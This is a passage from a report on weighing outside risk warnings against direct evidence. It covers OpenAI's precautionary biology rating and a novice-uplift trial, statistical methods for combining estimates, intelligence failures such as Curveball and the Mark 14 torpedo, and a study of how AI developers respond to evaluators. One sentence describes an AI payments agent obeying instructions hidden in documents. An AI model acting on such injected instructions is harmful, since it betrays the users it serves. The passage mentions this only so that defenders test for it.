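These experiments are a limited guide to how organisations behave. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but suggests that their caution may still make sense because too much trust can have very bad results outside the laboratory. The adviser in a laboratory has no product to sell, and the experimenter knows the right answer. In a bank, one department runs the trial, another reads the report and a committee settles on a figure. The committee's discussion may correct its members' errors or make them worse. The managers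 can use the experiments to predict the likely direction of an error, but not its size.

### A precautionary rating and a trial that found little

A disagreement about AI and biological risk shows how a warning and a test can both be sound. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. That rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. The company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating on the same grounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

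Outside readers drew different lessons from OpenAI's test results. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the product performed much like the earlier model o3 on tests of dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* emphasised that it appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. Both can be right, because the product could perform much like o3 overall and still appear riskier on some tests. Fortune (2025) explained the rating by telling readers that the model can provide meaningful assistance to novices, without mentioning the doubt about this.

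*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to both leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so these filters cannot explain the result.

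Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model is right.) So AI may have made success somewhat less likely or more than doubled it. Other results point towards some benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the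 researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's rating. OpenAI decided that the possibility of serious help was large enough to justify extra safeguards, and a trial whose interval reaches 2.62 leaves that possibility open. OpenAI did not claim to have measured any uplift, the increase in what people can do when they have the model. The trial would be strong evidence against a claim that these models made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

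The rating also concerns severe harm, while the trial's participants worked on separate, partly simplified tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. ChatGPT agent is not among the models that Hong and colleagues list. Their estimate averages over all the novices, including some who hardly used the AI, but a developer has more reason to worry about misuse by the few who would use it best.

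The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would welcome a finding of little uplift. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started work and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. These steps make it much harder to steer a result, but they do not cover the pooled estimate, which came later.

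The trial offers little reassurance about a 2026 model. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models they used often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and Hong and colleagues report that newer, specialised systems make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. The researchers also expect people to get better at using AI, and warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk".

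### Combining two estimates

Suppose a fictional outside panel had estimated a 2.5-fold uplift for the models and tasks in the trial. An organisation can combine this estimate with the trial's result by *inverse-variance weighting*, which gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Uplift is a ratio, so the calculation uses natural logarithms, which put a doubling and a halving equally far from no effect.

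The trial's estimate becomes y₁ = ln 1.4 = 0.34. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the trial's standard deviation is s₁ = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 = 0.32. For the panel, y₂ = ln 2.5 = 0.92, and we assume s₂ = 0.5.

An organisation can first check whether the two estimates conflict. They differ by 0.58, and if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.32² + 0.5²), or 0.59. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so the gap can be explained without assuming that either source made a mistake.

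If the errors are independent, the formulas are:

combined estimate = (y₁/s₁² + y₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

The trial gets 71% of the weight and the panel 29%. The combined estimate is 0.505 (an uplift of about 1.66-fold), with a standard deviation of 0.27.

The errors may well not be independent. The panel's members might have read an early draft of the trial, or both sources might have chosen tasks that are unusually easy for AI to help with. The correlation r measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. With correlated errors, the formulas become:

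weight on the panel = (s₁² − r·s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

combined variance = s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)

The trial gets the rest of the weight, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Estimate used | Weight on the panel | Uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% | 1.40 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Panel alone | 100% | 2.50 | 0.94 to 6.66 |
| Both, independent | 29% | 1.66 | 0.98 to 2.81 |
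| Both, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 1.50 | 0.81 to 2.78 |
| Both, correlation 0.8 | −27% | 1.20 | 0.66 to 2.20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, including the panel moves the estimate a little but barely reduces its standard deviation, from 0.32 for the trial alone to 0.316 for the two combined.

The estimate of 1.20 in the last row follows from the formula, even though it is lower than either source's estimate. The formula gives the less precise source a negative weight when the correlation is higher than s₁/s₂, here 0.64. If the sources share most of their errors and the less precise one gives a much higher estimate, the shared error has probably pushed both estimates up. That reasoning is sound only if somebody knows the correlation well, and people rarely do, so the managers should set a negative weight to zero and use the better source alone.

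Shared errors also limit how much an organisation can learn from many reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that their precision has an upper limit that is often very low. If n sources are equally precise and each pair has the same correlation r, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two independent ones.

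The correlation is hard to estimate, and according to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, the combined result is quite sensitive to it. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested several ways of asking people to judge a correlation. Direct estimates varied less than estimates derived from other questions, and averaging the answers from several methods could improve accuracy. The bank can list what the two sources share, such as test cases, software or staff, and repeat the calculation with a low and a high correlation. If both lead to the same decision, the bank doesn't need an exact figure.

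An assessor can be overconfident, so the standard deviations also need checking. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe Cooke's method, which evaluates experts' performance before combining their estimates. The bank could ask the panel for 90% ranges on ten questions whose answers it already knows. If only five of the ranges contained the right answer, the panel's true standard deviation would be roughly 2.4 times the stated one, or 1.2 instead of 0.5. The combined uplift would then fall to about 1.45-fold, even if the errors were independent.

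The formulas work only if both sources estimate the same quantity. Suppose the panel was judging 2026 models instead. The trial would then be a less certain guide to the uplift in question, so the manager could add a standard deviation of, say, 0.6 for changes since the trial. The trial's standard deviation would rise to √(0.32² + 0.6²), or 0.68. The panel would get about two-thirds of the weight, and the combined uplift would be about 2.0-fold. That is probably still too low, because newer models are more likely to have increased the uplift for novices than reduced it.

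### Settling a disagreement

Managers who can find out why two estimates differ should average them only as a last resort. In decision A, the security team's estimate of 6% and the consultant's estimate of 15% support opposite decisions if the directors use the stricter threshold of 8%.

The security team should write down its estimate and reasons before it reads the consultant's report. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards how far its 6% was independent. But writing down a first estimate also recreates the conditions of the experiments in which people cling to their own view, so the managers should decide in advance how much weight to give the report. Elga gives another reason to set the weight in advance. It would be absurd for people to conclude that they are better judges than an adviser merely because they disagreed with her and assumed that she made most of the mistakes.

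Next, the team and the consultant should split their estimates into parts that they can compare:

| | Security team | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable group attacks the bank | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it then gets in | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that staff miss it until the damage is done | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 6% | 15% |

To find out which assumption explains most of the gap, the managers can replace the team's figures with the consultant's, one at a time. Using the consultant's figure for getting in raises the team's estimate from 6% to 7.5%, which is still below the threshold. Using the consultant's figure for staff missing the attack raises it from 6% to 12%. The managers should therefore test whether staff notice intruders, which doesn't require much knowledge of AI.

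Suppose the bank hires testers to carry out 20 harmless intrusions at unannounced times, starting from inside the network. If staff miss nine of them, the two estimates become 9% and about 11%. The team and the consultant still disagree about how easily an attacker gets in, but both estimates are above 8%, so the bank should bring the repairs forward. If staff miss only five, the estimates become 5% and about 6%, and the bank can keep to its schedule. If they miss seven, the estimates stay on opposite sides of the threshold, at 7% and about 9%, and the managers have to weigh the two or pay for more intrusions.

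Nine misses in twenty intrusions give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 66%. The testers should also work as fast as the newest models, because staff who catch a slow human intruder may miss a fast automated one. If the testers are slower, the true chance of missing an attack is probably higher than the measured rate, which is another reason to start the repairs.

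Sometimes the managers cannot test the assumption that matters, for example because it concerns the criminals' intentions. They then have to combine the estimates, compare the result with the threshold and record the assumption they could not check, so that they know what to look for in the next report.

### When the harm is irreversible

The main reason to act on a warning that the evidence does not yet confirm is that a decision-maker can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but cannot undo an epidemic. The threshold formula also supports acting early. If a safeguard costs 1 million and halves the risk of a loss of 10 billion, the threshold is 0.02%, and evidence can put the probability above that while still being far from definitive. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as this kind of precaution.

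A precaution can still have drawbacks. OpenAI released the product with stronger safeguards rather than withholding it. AI Lab Watch observed that the company's case for safety now depended on those safeguards for the first time. The rating therefore shifted the question from what the model could do to how well the safeguards worked, which also needs evidence.

One objection to a policy of caution is that it rewards alarming reports. If the bank spent 0.4 million on every such warning, 50 warnings in a year would cost it 20 million, as much as the attack it fears. Consultants who sell repairs would learn that describing the worst scenario gets the quickest response. A developer might also not mind a rating that makes its product sound dangerous, since it makes the product seem powerful.

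A manager who has only the panel's report has more reason to act if the panel is less sure of the same central estimate. This is because expected harm depends on the average uplift, which grows with uncertainty. The average is e^(y + s²/2), where y is the central estimate and s is the standard deviation, both on the logarithmic scale. The panel's central estimate of 2.5-fold has an average of about 2.8-fold. If the panel doubled its standard deviation to 1, the average would rise to about 4.1-fold, even though the panel had learned nothing new.

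A second source removes much of that advantage. When the manager combines the panel's estimate with the trial's, assuming their errors are independent, the average uplift is about 1.72-fold. If the panel doubles its standard deviation, the average falls to 1.55-fold, because the vaguer estimate gets less weight. A vague report is therefore less likely to alarm an organisation that has its own evidence, even from a small test.

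If the bank has no such evidence, it can ask the assessor to give a probability and name an observation that would lower it. The bank can then choose a reversible precaution and set a date to review it. If the assessor cannot name any observation that would change its mind, the bank should give the warning less weight, however severe the harm it describes.

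## Failures in intelligence and defence decisions

Governments had to weigh reports against direct observation long before AI, and later inquiries have shown in some detail how they did it. In three well-documented failures, concerning Iraq's weapons, the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and a faulty American torpedo, officials trusted a report or an authority more than what people could see or measure. In a fourth, before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence made the opposite mistake and trusted its own assessment over outside warnings.

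### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the estimate expressed "high confidence" that it had biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains in detail what went wrong.

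The biological claim depended almost entirely on Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed on almost 100 reports from him. In December 2000 analysts attributed the claim to a single source and cautioned that they could not confirm it, but by October 2002 they were crediting "multiple" sources. Three other people had described mobile plants, but each had supplied only one report, and the DIA had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator.

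Some direct evidence cast doubt on Curveball's account of the trailers. In 2001 two foreign services noticed a wall in overhead images, across the path the trailers supposedly took. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The foreign service that handled Curveball would not let Americans question him, and had told them that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000 found that he had a bad hangover and spoke English very well.

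In December 2002 a CIA officer from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service handling the source argued that nobody should rely on him. A CIA weapons analyst replied that the source's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The officer objected that the corroboration proved only that the source had been to the places he described, but the analyst's view prevailed. A summary of the meeting added that American contractors had built a plant to the source's description and that it worked. That test showed that such a plant was possible, but was not evidence that Iraq had one.

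Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, apparently unaware of the doubts. The head of the division remembers warning the CIA's deputy director, who does not remember it, and the commission could not settle the matter. After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. He was also abroad on the supposed date of an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

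Curveball's story had also influenced a separate judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little chemical programme left. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Much of the confidence in both judgements therefore came from the same informant.

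### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes, which Iraq was trying to buy in 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. In August 2001 they published a detailed assessment of the tubes in Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. The new tubes had the same dimensions, and Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in those rockets.

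The government had samples of the tubes and could test them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year, and its own prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had been four to five times as productive. A CIA contractor spun a tube successfully at 60,000 revolutions per minute. Later tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractor sent corrected figures that supported the CIA, but the Energy Department was not persuaded.

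All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, but they disagreed about whether it intended to. Spinning the tubes faster could not resolve that disagreement. The tubes' exact match with the rockets was much better evidence, because it would be expected if the tubes were for rockets but a strange coincidence if they were for centrifuges.

One CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected this simple and informative test in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took the price Iraq paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a special purpose, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27.

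The CIA drew confidence from expert opinion at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, which considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The CIA deferred to the center because of its official status, when a question or two would have shown how little its analysts knew.

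The CIA's view prevailed in the estimate, over dissents from the Energy and State Departments. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though it noted some unresolved details, such as Iraq's acceptance of lower-quality tubes for its rockets while it was still trying to buy better ones abroad.

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other purchases and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. Each side therefore rejected the evidence that the other found decisive, but readers of the estimate saw mainly that most agencies agreed.

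### The inspections

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in autumn 2002, after four years away. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled nuclear matters, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. When it received the documents behind the Niger story, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The CIA could have examined the same papers months earlier.

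The searches for other banned weapons were also finding little. According to Global Policy Forum, the Butler report, Britain's official review of the intelligence, described it as surprising that neither policymakers nor the agencies re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003 as these results came in. American analysts had long treated failed searches as a sign of good hiding places. One CIA memorandum cited "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors as an indication that the mobile plants were "well hidden".

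The analysts had reason to be suspicious. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. Iraq also concealed the extent of its biological programme until 1995. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review (obtained by the National Security Archive, 2012), blamed "analyst liabilities" such as a failure to see Iraq's behaviour from Iraq's side. Extracts in Time describe how knowledge of past deception strongly influences an analyst's later judgements. When Iraq began to disclose more, analysts found it hard to accept its new statements.

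A failed search should still have lowered their confidence somewhat. Suppose analysts were 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and that inspectors had a 30% chance of finding them if they existed. After a failed search, the probability should be:

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1) = 86%

If the probability that the weapons existed was 90% before the search, and the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed, a failed search would lower the probability to 73%. Failure in a better search should lower it further. A failed search can never raise the probability, because a search is always at least as likely to fail when there is nothing to find as when there is.

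*Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review for the CIA by former senior intelligence officers, noted that a secretive regime can hardly prove it has no weapons. The agencies had nevertheless required something close to such proof. Nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

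### Whether political pressure shaped the estimates

The Bush administration wanted support for its policy on Iraq, and people still disagree about whether this influenced the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it did, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that political pressure had changed their judgements. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who held confidential interviews for a separate inquiry into the agency's reassessments after the war, reached the same view.

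Kerr and colleagues note that policymakers repeatedly asked for links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda. Analysts searched hard for them, but the agencies maintained that the two had no operational relationship. If pressure alone had been enough to produce the answers officials wanted, it should have worked there too. On weapons, analysts and officials already agreed, so pressure may only have reinforced the analysts' existing view. Kerr and colleagues consider the effect of pressure an "open question".

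According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), the shift in the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Endowment points to Vice President Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the agencies' haste in writing the estimate, the many dissents in it, and the Pentagon's creation of its own intelligence operation. In *You Can't Handle the Truth*, Cirincione (2005) asks why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates until 2002.

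Some estimates had already become less cautious, which is part of the answer. The agencies raised their biological assessments in 2000 and 2001 because of Curveball, and the CIA reached its view of the tubes in 2001. The chemical estimate is harder to explain. The Philadelphia research institute FPRI notes that no earlier estimate had put Iraq's stockpile above 100 tons, and that the agencies raised the upper limit to 500 tons without new information to support it.

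The WMD Commission offers a more innocent explanation for part of the change. Analysts believed Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year because satellite images showed more activity at ammunition depots. But the United States had more than doubled its collection of images of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much coverage had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from looking more often. A bank that doubled its checks on an AI agent could make the same mistake if it compared the number of faults it found with last year's.

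The commission's finding has limits because its mandate did not cover how policymakers used intelligence, it took no testimony under oath, and an analyst may not notice the influence of a climate that everybody shares. One Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding. The removal of two analysts who had challenged the CIA's claims, Cirincione's most striking evidence, cannot have affected the 2002 estimate because they raised their objections after the invasion.

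In Britain, the Butler report concluded that the government's wish for a document to support its policy had "put a strain" on the committee that wrote it, according to RFE/RL, but it found no intention to mislead Parliament or the public. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst of the Persian Gulf, argued in a Brookings essay (2016) that the agencies had overestimated Iraq's programmes and that the administration then stretched their estimates. The evidence fits that view best. Officials probably did not dictate the main judgements, but they made it less likely that anyone would re-examine them and removed doubts from what the public read. The CIA's public paper of October 2002 left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between agencies.

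### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. American agencies then estimated how many missiles it would soon have:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
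|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 possible during 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The early figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but many readers took them as forecasts of what it would build. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the country, and the photographs showed no large missile force. The Air Force argued that the missiles might be in areas the planes had not covered. This was a fair objection, because there were few flights and the Soviet Union was enormous.

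President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap but did not publish his best evidence because he did not want to reveal the secret U-2 flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in early 1961 his administration sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. By then, the first successful Corona spy satellite mission, in August 1960, had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As coverage grew, analysts could count launchers instead of estimating what factories could produce, and the estimate fell sharply. By most later accounts, the Soviet Union had about four operational launchers in 1961.

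The Air Force rejected even the September count and put the number at about 50. Army and Navy intelligence had been giving much lower figures than the Air Force for some time. Each service had an interest in its answer. A large Soviet force, for example, strengthened the Air Force's case for more missiles. A reader without access to secrets could have noticed that the services disagreed and that nobody had shown evidence of missiles deployed in such numbers.

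### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines relied on the Mark 14 torpedo. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed it, assured crews that it worked. Captains soon reported that well-aimed shots had no effect, and some suspected that the torpedoes were running under their targets. The bureau blamed the crews. This was plausible, because submarines miss for many reasons and a captain under attack is poorly placed to see where his torpedo went.

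Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Western Australia, used a fishing net to settle how deep the torpedoes ran. In June 1942 his crews fired three through it and measured the depth of each hole. Two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set to run at the surface cut it at 11 feet. On average, they ran about 11 feet deeper than set.

The bureau replied that the results were unreliable because the torpedoes had not been properly balanced for the trial. Lockwood corrected the balance and repeated the test in July, and a torpedo set to 10 feet went through the net at 21 feet. After pressure from the head of the Navy, the bureau ran its own tests and admitted in August that the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep.

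The bureau had tested the torpedo's depth before the war, but with practice heads lighter than the real warhead. Its test instrument also had the same design flaw as the torpedo's own depth sensor, so their readings matched because both were wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Lockwood's net was a crude way to measure depth, but it did not have that flaw.

Correcting the depth exposed two other faults. The magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's hull, often went off too early or not at all. Admiral Nimitz ordered his Pacific submarines to disconnect it in June 1943. That left the contact exploder. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker, and most hit without exploding. Lockwood's staff then dropped torpedoes from a crane onto a steel plate. About seven in ten failed when they struck it squarely and far fewer failed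 at an angle, which meant that the best-aimed shots had been the most likely to fail. The Navy redesigned the firing pin that autumn, almost two years after the first complaints.

The bureau's reluctance to fire expensive torpedoes in tests should have been a warning sign. It had exploded hardly any with the new magnetic device before the war, so it had little evidence for its confidence. A buyer of an AI system can likewise ask the supplier how often it has tested the complete product in the form customers will use.

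### Israel in October 1973

Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had a theory that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers or missiles that could deter Israeli strikes deep inside its territory, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on good information about Egyptian thinking, some of it from a well-placed agent. But in October 1972 President Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, which made the theory out of date.

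Israel received warnings from several sources. On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir in a secret meeting that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Israeli observers could see Egyptian troops and bridging equipment gathering along the Suez Canal. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, described the Egyptian preparations in detail but explained them as an exercise and still considered an attack unlikely.

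Aman's view prevailed until that night, when the agent told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Israel started to call up its reserves on the morning of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Aman's confidence had some basis in experience. In the spring of 1973, the army had raised its readiness at considerable cost after similar warnings, while Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, had predicted that there would be no war. He was right, and his reputation rose. But one correct forecast was weak evidence for the theory, particularly since Egypt may only have postponed its attack. Aman could have tested the theory better by listing the signs it would expect if Egypt did intend to attack, many of which were already visible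 across the canal.

The cabinet, which had no assessment of its own, made a different error by deferring too much to Aman. American agencies also largely expected no war, partly because they assumed that Israel would know best. Over Iraq, the American analysts who trusted Curveball also dismissed what foreign inspectors were finding. The same organisation can therefore trust one outside source too much and another too little. Always preferring one's own people would have helped the submarine crews, but it would have made Aman even slower to listen to outsiders.

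### How far four failures can guide a decision

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone wrong, so these cases cannot show how often reliance on an outside assessment works. Suppose analysts produce 1,000 assessments and 50 are wrong. If 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the sound ones depend on a single source, then 40 wrong assessments and 190 sound ones do. An inquiry into the failures would find that 80% had this weakness. But only 40 of the 230 assessments with the weakness, or about 17%, are wrong, so a manager who finds it in a new assessment has good reason to check the assessment but not to reject it.

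According to Kerr and colleagues, the same agencies that misjudged Iraq's weapons accurately forecast how the war would develop, how it would affect oil markets and how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react. Policymakers accepted the mistaken technical analysis of the weapons but paid little attention to the accurate work on Iraq after Saddam.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain about Iraq without reversing their conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors, and few people could convincingly explain why it would behave this way if it had nothing left to hide. Similarly, the failed searches in the earlier calculation reduced a 90% probability but left it well above half. Lower certainty could still have mattered, because a government that was 70% sure might have given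 the inspectors more time than one that was 95% sure.

Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and most reforms reduce one kind of error by increasing another. If Israel had mobilised after every warning, it would have borne the expense of many false alarms, and its leaders might have stopped listening. American analysts leaned towards the worst case over Iraq, partly because they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons it had. The natural lesson of 2003 is to demand stronger evidence, which conflicts with the natural lesson of 1973, to act on weaker warnings.

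Betts's argument is not an excuse for every failure. Nobody could have known what Sadat was thinking, but the Navy could have fired a torpedo through a net in 1940, and the CIA could have looked up the dimensions of an Italian rocket. These checks would have taken almost no time or money and would not have increased the risk of the opposite error.

Measuring how accurate assessments usually are requires scoring the ordinary ones as well as the failures. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports, each with a probability attached, against what happened. The forecasts were very good at distinguishing events that occurred from those that did not, and accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and results were better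 on easy questions than on hard ones.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their figures implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more accurate by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

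The study covers one unit, whose analysts stated their probabilities as numbers, a practice many agencies avoid. It also counts only forecasts that could later be checked against outcomes. Judging whether a hostile government has hidden weapons is a different task, and analysts often don't find out quickly whether they were right. Still, a policymaker who remembered Iraq and discounted this unit's forecasts as overconfident would have made them less accurate.

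## Failures in AI risk assessment

Nobody can yet score warnings about AI the way Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian forecasts, because few of them come with a probability and many concern harms that may never happen or may still be years away. It is easier to observe what people did after they received a warning.

### Findings without a visible response

An outside evaluator who finds a fault in a model cannot repair it, so the finding reduces the risk only if the developer, customers or governments act on it. To find out how often developers act, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Harvard's Belfer Center released their results on 18 November 2026 in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

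The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models. Casper and his co-authors first selected the adverse findings that were based on tests or other evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

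For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific response in proportion to the risk. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 findings had such a response, leaving 154 (86%) without one.

Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to the public evidence, of which there is little, so their study does not show that developers ignore 86% of what outsiders tell them. The 154 findings are only about 14% of the original 1,120. A company may also repair a fault without announcing it, perhaps because a description of the repair would help attackers, or because its own staff had already found the same fault. The study would find responses to 14% of the significant faults if developers repaired 70% of them and publicly credited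 the outside finding for one repair in five, or if they repaired only 14% and gave credit every time.

Some of the findings may also have been mistaken. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A developer that knows an evaluator misread a result has good reason to leave its model unchanged, though it could still publish an explanation. Casper co-wrote both papers, which favour a stronger position for outside evaluators, so a sceptical reader would want to see how the researchers classified individual findings.

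A better way to measure repairs would be to rerun the original tests on the developers' current models. The bank can do this on a small scale. If an outside report finds that the model behind the payments agent obeys instructions hidden in documents, the security team can try the same attack on the bank's own version. Until someone has run that test, or the supplier has explained what it changed, the managers should assume that the fault is still there.

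The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes.

A buyer who reads only system cards may never see adverse findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. Developers also fund some of the outside groups that help evaluate their systems.

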